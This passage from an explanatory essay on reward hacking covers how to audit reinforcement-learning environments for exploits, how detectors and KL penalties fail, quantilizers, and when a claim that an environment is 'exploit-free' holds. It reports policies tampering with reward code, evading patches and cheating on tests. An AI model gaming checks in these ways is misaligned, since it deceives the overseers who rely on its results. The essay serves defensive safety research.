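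Beigi and colleagues measured the score's 40-step lead over the hack rate with this training recipe, and a different learning rate or batch size could change it. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, although the score also led the hack rate at nearby thresholds. They tested only coding tasks with known exploits.

The score also measures whether a model can explain an exploit it is shown, which is easier than discovering one. In one example, the model was already using the equality trick at step 40, long before the average score passed the threshold. So PRIME, like SimHack, is more useful for predicting when a known exploit will take over than when a policy will first sample one. A high score also doesn't guarantee more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in a comparison of model families, at 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

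### Testing a policy against a known list

An auditor who already knows of some exploits can leave them in the environment, run the policy and count how many it finds. A policy that finds six out of ten reaches 60 percent of the known exploits with the recipe and budget used.

Liu and colleagues collected 32 sets of real rules whose loopholes regulators or other institutions had later closed, including rules on insider trading, airline tickets and drug patents. They removed the later amendments and turned each set of rules into a simulated environment. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that would score well, using a prompt that didn't mention loopholes. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted what each plan would achieve and scored it.

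After each training step, Gemini wrote a new rule to close each loophole that had worked. The policy saw these rules in its next prompt, and any plan that broke one received no reward. With only 60 rollouts per environment, the policy found loopholes matching 61.25 percent of the historical amendments.

Most of that reach was there before training. Sixty plans from the untrained model, with no new rules, covered 53.75 percent of the amendments. On a separate set of 20 fictional environments with planted loopholes, the untrained model scored 60.6 percent and the trained one 52.1 percent. Very few discoveries can also account for a large share, because one plan can match several amendments. A single plan for buying airline tickets matched nine out of ten.

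The patches redirected the search for loopholes without ending it. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 steps in five environments and recorded between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Some later plans used new loopholes. Others, in both the drug-patent and credit-card environments, kept the old one but complied with the wording of the new rule, which had banned the visible behaviour and left the underlying gap open. The patches did have some effect, as most environments reached their highest scores early. By the last step, the pass rate was zero in four of the five, although each step had only six plans.

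The 61 percent figure is a share of known loopholes, not of all loopholes. The list contains only loopholes that someone noticed and an institution then closed or tried to close, and these are probably easier to find than the rest. The model may also have read about some of them during its initial training, although that can't explain its results in the fictional environments. Of the distinct plans from the historical environments, 12.8 percent matched no known amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may not work.

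Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If a list contains L exploits, a policy finds F, and M are in both, the same method estimates the total number of exploits as L × F/M. For example, if the list contains ten exploits and the policy finds eight, six of them on the list, the estimated total is about 13.

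The estimate assumes that exploits on the list are no more likely than others to turn up in the audit. This is almost certainly false, because people and policies both tend to find the easy exploits. That makes M too large and the estimated total too small. In the date task, if the list contains A and B and the audit also finds A and B, the estimated total is 2 × 2/2, or two exploits, which leaves out C because it was in neither count.

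### Exploits that the detector misses

All these methods depend on recognizing an exploit when it appears. If a classifier misses one, the audit counts that rollout as an honest success.

If a detector recognizes a share d of exploits and finds none in n rollouts, the zero-count bound on the true rate is about 3/(nd). When Liu and colleagues asked the model to judge its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found. With a detector that weak, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 in 10,000 after 10,000 apparently clean rollouts, or 800 exploits in a million rollouts. An auditor usually won't know d for exploits that nobody has seen, since measuring it requires examples.

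Detectors can also fail on kinds of exploit they weren't trained on. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, an Auditor trained on code gaming detected it with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Versions trained on flattery or on overlong answers scored 0.58 and 0.55 at detecting code gaming.

False alarms are also a problem when exploits are rare. The Auditor's error rates ranged from about 4 to 9 percent. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest rollouts, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million rollouts, and the ten uses of exploit B would be mixed in with them.

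It helps to check the result instead of the method. An auditor who ran each finished program on secret dates would catch both A and B without having to recognize either trick. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar by computing a true reward that was not used in training. But this requires a task with a second, independent check that does not share the flaw. If C corrupts the secret test in the same way as the visible one, the audit will count every occurrence of C as an honest pass, so a trillion clean rollouts will be no better evidence about C than ten thousand.

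## Should "exploit-free" be defined relative to a policy?

An environment owner whose audit finds no exploits still has to decide what to claim. "Exploit-free" can mean at least four things, depending on which policies and how many rollouts the claim covers. In the table, π(X) is the probability that one rollout of the policy π uses any exploit in the environment.

| Sense | What must hold | In symbols |
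|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No possible policy ever uses an exploit | π(X) = 0 for every π |
| For a class | Every policy in a stated class Π uses exploits in at most a share ε of its rollouts | π(X) ≤ ε for every π in Π |
| For a sample | N rollouts from one fixed policy have at most a chance δ of including an exploit | 1 − (1 − π(X))^N ≤ δ |
| For a run | A training run with a stated recipe and budget has at most a chance δ of sampling an exploit, counting every policy that arises along the way | P(any rollout in the run uses an exploit) ≤ δ |

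The class sense needs a tolerance ε above zero. An ordinary language model gives almost every text nonzero probability, so a class containing one such model could meet a tolerance of zero only if the environment had no exploits.

The run sense is slightly stricter than "no reachable exploits", because an exploit counts as reachable only if training is also likely to reinforce it. Sampling is easier to check than reinforcement, and the stricter definition is more cautious.

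Most audits test the sample sense, which is not enough by itself because training changes the policy that produced the sample. Suppose an exploit has a rate of 1 in a billion under the starting policy. An audit of a million rollouts then has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. Suppose also that training on other tasks adds 0.1 per step to the exploit's log-odds, the invented figure from the earlier transfer example. At 256 rollouts per step, the expected total number of uses reaches one after about 130 steps, or 33,000 rollouts, which is about a thirtieth of the number audited.

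Denison and colleagues measured such a change. Training a model on milder forms of gaming made it much more likely to tamper with its reward code.

If every policy in a class has at most a chance ε of sampling an exploit per rollout, and every policy that arises during a training run belongs to that class, then the chance of sampling an exploit in N rollouts is at most Nε. To keep that bound to 1 percent over a million rollouts, ε must be no more than 1 in 100 million. It is difficult to show that training never produces a policy outside the class.

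### The case for a relative definition

The argument for defining "exploit-free" relative to a policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost no environment meets the absolute standard.
2. An exploit that no rollout uses does not affect the training run.
3. Engineers have limited time for repairs.
4. So they should repair the exploits that the run can reach, and "exploit-free" should mean that none of those remain.

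It's plausible that almost no environment running on ordinary software meets the absolute standard, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes that conclusion hard to avoid even in theory. But parts of an environment can meet the standard. Weekdays in the modern calendar repeat every 400 years, so if the date task covers one such cycle, the checking function could test all 146,097 dates. That would remove exploit A for every policy, because a program that memorized all the answers would be clumsy but correct. Moving the checking function to a machine that the policy can't write to would remove exploit B for every policy, but neither change would remove exploit C.

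As Turner argued, an exploit's reward has no effect on the update if no rollout uses the exploit. Rewards for other behavior can still move the policy toward it. A policy might find the checking function, read it, and then solve the task honestly. Training would reinforce the reading along with the solution, and the next policy would be closer to using exploit B even though no rollout had used it. Engineers also have to choose repairs before the run, when they can only estimate which exploits will go unused.

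Time is limited, as Anthropic's trouble vetting environments as fast as it produced them shows. But the likeliest exploits needn't always be fixed first, because some repairs take less work and some exploits do more harm. Moving the checking function might take an hour and would remove every exploit that works by editing it, including ones nobody has thought of. A rare exploit that gave the policy control of other machines could deserve attention before a common one that only produced wrong weekdays.

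With those adjustments, the premises support doing the work in a particular order. They don't establish the last part of the conclusion, because an engineer can have good reasons to leave C alone without having any reason to deny that it exists.

One practical objection to the relative definition is that reach is hard to measure. A single exploit found in the code refutes an absolute claim, but a claim about a run depends on a forecast of training, and supporting it can take far more clean rollouts than the run itself contains. The reply is that absolute claims are nearly impossible to prove for a real sandbox, so a buyer who insists on one will get either no claim or a false one. An honest upper bound on the risk of one run is more useful, even if it is loose.

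Another objection is that companies reuse environments for stronger models, so a claim can become outdated while the environment is still in use. Naming the policy and the date in the claim solves this in principle, but someone has to pass those details on with the environment, and it is easier to pass on only the word "exploit-free".

Deployment can also involve many more attempts than training. Suppose a finished policy uses an exploit once in 10 million rollouts. A million rollouts would have about a 10 percent chance of including one use. If customers then gave the policy 100 million similar tasks, about ten of those tasks would only appear to be finished. Those uses wouldn't reinforce the exploit unless the company trained on the records, but the customers would still have the broken work. A claim about training therefore can't substitute for a claim about deployment, which needs its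 own budget of attempts.

The most serious objection is that when a weak policy finds no exploits, people will conclude that the environment has none. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues first trained never learned to cheat on the number puzzle. An owner who had tried only those six could have honestly called the environment exploit-free, and a buyer who trained one of the other two would have ended up with a model that cheats.

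More careful wording can answer much of this objection. "This run has at most a 1 percent chance of sampling an exploit" is plainly a claim about a run, while "This environment is exploit-free" sounds like a claim about the environment, even if the term is defined relative to a policy. It is probably best to use the relative sense when deciding what to repair and to reserve the unqualified term for the absolute sense.

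### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Very different rewards can't be safe over all policies, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimization. A common way to do this is to penalize the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

The penalty is a weight b times the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the reference. To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of how much more probable the trained policy makes each rollout than the reference does, and average over the trained policy's rollouts. Write a(y) for the reference probability of a rollout y, r(y) for its reward, and q for the trained policy. Training then tries to maximize

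E_q[r] − b × KL(q‖a).

The best policy is

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the definitions shows that the objective equals b ln Z − b × KL(q‖p) for any policy q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so p is the unique best choice.

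Dividing p for one rollout by p for another cancels Z. The ratio of their probabilities is the reference ratio times exp(difference in reward/b). As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, equal steps in reward therefore become exponential steps in probability. The earlier calculation for a trained adversary used a special case of this rule. If an exploit earns a fixed gain over everything else the policy might do,

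optimal odds = reference odds × exp(gain/b).

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million rollouts and the gain is 1.

| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Exploit rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2 percent |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8 percent |

Halving b squares the multiplier, so the exploit goes abruptly from rare to dominant as b falls. It reaches half of all rollouts when b is about 0.072. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula's reference odds as the starting belief and the reward as evidence, which counts for more when b is smaller.

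A gain of 1 over everything else means that every honest attempt fails. If honest attempts pass 80 percent of the time under the reference policy, their probability gets the same boost as the exploit's, and the exploit's probability stays at about 1 in 800,000 even at b = 0.05. If honest attempts passed only 1 time in 10,000, the exploit's probability would still be limited to about 1 percent. On hard tasks, a slightly better starting policy can therefore do more to prevent the exploit than a slightly stronger penalty.

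The formula can also be solved for the penalty needed to support a given claim. Suppose the owner wants at most a 1 percent chance of seeing an exploit in a million rollouts from the final policy, which means a rate of at most 1 in 100 million. On a task with no honest successes, b must be at least 0.11 to meet that limit for exploit C. No penalty is strong enough for exploit B, because its reference rate of 1 in 100,000 is already too high.

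### When that guarantee lapses

The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may not reach that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't represent the ideal distribution. The paper predicts qualitatively that, with a small b, the easiest way for such a network to earn reward is to put nearly all its probability on a few outputs that score 1. Those outputs could be exploits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the path of training instead of its end point. In that model, any penalty above zero keeps the share of bad answers below 100 percent, even when the reward favours them, but that share can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent as the penalty shrinks.

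Neither result shows that the exploit rate stays below its final value during training, so a claim about the optimum is weaker than a claim about the whole run.

The reward also has to be bounded, or very large scores have to be rare enough for Z to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors in a learned reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are not exponentially rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, and the date task's reward can't exceed 1, so this problem affects other kinds of environment more.

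The penalty can also measure the wrong kind of distance. Laidlaw and colleagues note that small changes in each action can lead to very different situations over a long task. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly less insulin at every step keeps a policy's actions close to the reference policy's but moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and action, and measure the difference with the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which penalizes large increases in probability much more than KL does.

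For a policy π and a base policy π₀, they prove that

[T(π) − T(π₀)]/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × {[P(π) − P(π₀)]/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)}.

Here T and P are the expected true and proxy rewards, σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and r is now the correlation between them. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the last term is 0.6, so if proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations, true reward is guaranteed to have risen too. This guarantee fails if π does anything that the base policy never does.

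The choice of divergence measure strongly affects how common a rare exploit can become. With divergence between whole rollouts limited to 1, an exploit with a reference rate of 1 in a million can grow to about 9.5 percent under KL but only to about 0.1 percent under chi-squared. In the insulin simulator, penalties on individual actions prevented the collapse in true reward but never improved on the base policy, while penalties on visited states and actions did. These results use each method's best penalty strength, which a company without access to the true reward would have to guess.

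All these guarantees assume that the reference policy is trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a mistake when the reference is a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. Suppose no programmer in the training data would ever replace the checking function, but the model's uncertainty leads it to give exploit B a probability of 1 in 100,000. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers, because the policy uses B about once in 100,000 rollouts and the programmers never would.

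Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized predictor. In a situation unlike anything in its data, such a predictor must give some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour, and pursuing maximum reward is a simple pattern. Some policy can therefore get nearly maximal reward with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. The size of that divergence depends mainly on how briefly the reward and the new situation can be described. More training data hardly helps, because simple new situations keep turning up. The researchers concede that present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. When they fine-tuned a language model as a test, the result was bad but not catastrophic.

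### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. With q = 0.01 it samples from the top 1 percent, and with q = 1 it samples from the whole distribution.

The guarantee follows from the definition, because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the reference's probability can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. An exploit that has a rate of 1 in a million under the reference therefore has a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from relying on this quantilizer is likewise at most 100 times that from relying on the reference, and that no other strategy can guarantee as much for as little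 risk.

Unlike the penalized optimum, this limit doesn't depend on the exploit's reward. If exploit C earned a reward of a million points, a penalty of b = 0.05 would be useless against it, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still use it at most once in 10 billion rollouts. For exploit B the limit is 1 in 1,000, which would allow 1,000 uses in a million rollouts.

A simple version draws 100 rollouts from the reference and keeps the best. An exploit can be selected only if it appears among the 100, so its rate is again at most 100 times the reference rate. This takes a lot of compute, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that it helps little, because harder selection makes the system more powerful but weakens the guarantee.

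The guarantee covers only one choice from one fixed reference. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses each step separately. Each choice can double the probability of the exploit's next step, so the whole exploit can become about a million times likelier. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repeated training has a similar effect. If a company trains the policy to imitate the best of 100 rollouts and uses the result as the next reference, three rounds can multiply an exploit's rate by a million.

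If the reference policy already exploits the reward often, the guarantee is worthless, because it only limits exploits to ten times an already high rate. *When to use quantilization* also notes that no bound is possible for a strategy that takes an action with zero probability under the reference. A true quantilizer never takes such an action, but a policy trained to resemble one might.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is not quantilization, so the 1/q limit doesn't apply to a normal run. The proposal is most useful as an example of a clearly defined class, which contains every policy that makes no rollout more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. If a training method could keep every policy inside that class, the Nε bound would turn the reference policy's exploit rate into a guarantee for the whole run.

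### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers accepted relative definitions of security long ago. Someone who guesses a secret key on the first try can read the message, so an exploit exists for almost every practical cipher. The exception is the one-time pad, which is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power but needs a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. For other ciphers, cryptographers typically claim that no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can succeed with more than a stated tiny probability. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a billion billion guesses per second would take about 10 trillion years.

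These claims can also become false over time. The US government adopted DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key, as a standard in 1977. In 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours. The cipher hadn't changed, but attackers had much faster hardware.

This is a respectable precedent for calling something "secure" even though a lucky enough attacker could break it, but the analogy is weaker than it first appears.

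A cryptographic claim covers every attacker within a stated resource limit, including those using methods nobody has thought of, whereas a clean audit of one policy covers only what that policy tends to do. A comparable claim that a reward is exploit-free would have to cover a class of policies, such as all policies that can make a million attempts of 500 turns each.

Even then, nobody has a good unit for a policy's strength. Cryptographers can count operations, and an owner can count rollouts and turns. But a single document in a model's training data, or a prompt that lists the steps of exploit C, can affect whether the policy reaches an exploit more than the number of rollouts or turns does.

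The biggest difference is that a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Its security comes from a mathematical problem that people have tried and failed to solve for years. C is rare because it is obscure. Once someone describes it, a policy can follow the description, and there is no key to change afterwards.

A policy in training also gets more help finding an exploit than an attacker gets guessing a cipher's key. A wrong key reveals almost nothing about the right one, but a rollout that gets halfway to an exploit may earn partial reward, and reinforcing a successful rollout makes the next success more likely.

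Owners can still benefit from assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the design. An auditor could list every known weakness in the policy's prompt and measure the exploit rate. That rate would overstate the risk in an ordinary run, but it would be much more reliable than a rate measured without the list if the information leaked.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company runs the same recipe ten times and an exploit takes over in one run. The best estimate of its chance per run is 10 percent, but with so few runs, anything from about 0.3 to 45 percent is plausible. The nine clean runs don't make the environment 90 percent exploit-free. If the true chance is 10 percent, there is a 65 percent chance that the exploit will take over in at least one of the next ten runs.

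The exploit should count as reachable, and the company should repair it, especially since it has already been found. Even ten clean runs wouldn't have shown that the exploit was unreachable, because they are compatible with a chance of up to 26 percent that it occurs in any given run.

An exploit that the model knows about but declines to use is harder to classify. In the run sense it may not count, because a policy that never tries an exploit never has it reinforced. But the low rate depends on the model's inclination. Training on other tasks can change that inclination, and so can a single sentence in the prompt, like the one Vaid added.

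An owner could reasonably say that the run is unlikely to sample such an exploit, but should still list it as existing and explain why its rate is low. The owner also has little excuse for leaving it in place. Limited time is mainly an excuse for exploits that take effort to find, and the model may have described this one in its own reasoning.

The remaining case is an exploit that becomes the most likely one after a patch. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem "nearest unblocked strategy". An article of that name on the website Arbital describes a system whose designers have forbidden its preferred action. The system often then chooses the most similar action that the new rule doesn't cover. If the designers forbid that as well, the same thing can happen again, particularly when the system gains new options.

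The article gives three conditions for expecting this:

- The system searches for anything that serves its goal, so whatever made the forbidden action attractive also favours its neighbours.
- The possibilities are too many and too complicated for the designers to list all the relevant neighbours. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, since anyone can check every square.
- The system has no complete specification of what the designers value. A chess program knows exactly which final positions are wins, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define winning.

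A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when rule changes blocked its strategies, it found similar ones. Some of the loopholes that Liu and colleagues patched came back in much the same way.

The change can be sudden, as the penalized optimum shows for a version of the date task that is too hard to solve honestly, with b = 0.05 and all three exploits in place.

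| Exploits repaired | Share using A | Share using B | Share using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95 percent | 0.05 percent | 1 in 20 billion |
| A | 0 | 99.98 percent | 1 in 10 million |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2,000 |

Repairing A makes B about 2,000 times as common, although B itself has not changed. An auditor who examined the final policy before the repair would have considered B a minor problem. But if honest attempts passed 80 percent of the time, B would stay near 1 in 80,000 after the repair, because the policy would already earn the same reward far more often through honest attempts.

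For a relative claim, a patched environment is therefore a new environment, and the owner has to audit it again. Repairs that leave fewer neighbours also help. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends allowing only approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones. In the date task, the policy could submit its function as plain text to a separate machine and have no other contact with the test. This would block B and many of its neighbours.

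### What a usable claim must name

A claim that another person can rely on needs six pieces of information. The right-hand column gives an example for the date task after repairs to A and B.

| Item | Why it matters | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Exploit rates differ between models and between saved versions of one model | The version saved on 1 October, before reinforcement learning |
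| Recipe | Task order, prompts, tools, group size, learning rate and penalty weight all affect what training reaches | The attached settings file, with 16 rollouts per task |
| Budget | More or longer attempts reach rarer exploits | 1 million rollouts of at most 100 turns |
| Detector | An audit can count only the exploits it recognizes | Secret dates checked on a separate machine, which caught 90 of 100 planted exploits |
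| Safety margin | The estimate has errors and the policy will change | 10 million clean audit rollouts, ten times the planned run |
| Change that voids the claim | The next user has to know when to repeat the audit | Any new model, tool, task, prompt or patch |

The safety margin is the easiest item to overstate. Even if the policy stays fixed and the audit is ten times as long as the run, 10 million clean rollouts with a detector that catches 90 percent of exploits are compatible with an exploit rate of about 1 in 3 million. That rate gives a 28 percent chance of at least one exploit in the run. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take about 330 million clean rollouts.

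The margin should be stated as a probability for the whole run, with supporting evidence, not just as a multiple of the budget. Several complete trial runs give better evidence of how the policy changes than a longer audit of the starting version, but they are expensive, and it takes about 300 clean runs to show that the chance of an exploit is at most 1 percent per run. For most environments, getting the probability low enough will also require repairs that remove whole groups of exploits for every policy.

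The owner should also check the claim during the run. Beigi and colleagues found that a rise in a policy's ability to explain exploits came before sustained hacking, so such a rise would be a good reason to pause and audit again. The claim should lapse if anyone publishes a working exploit for the environment, because the next model's training data may include it.
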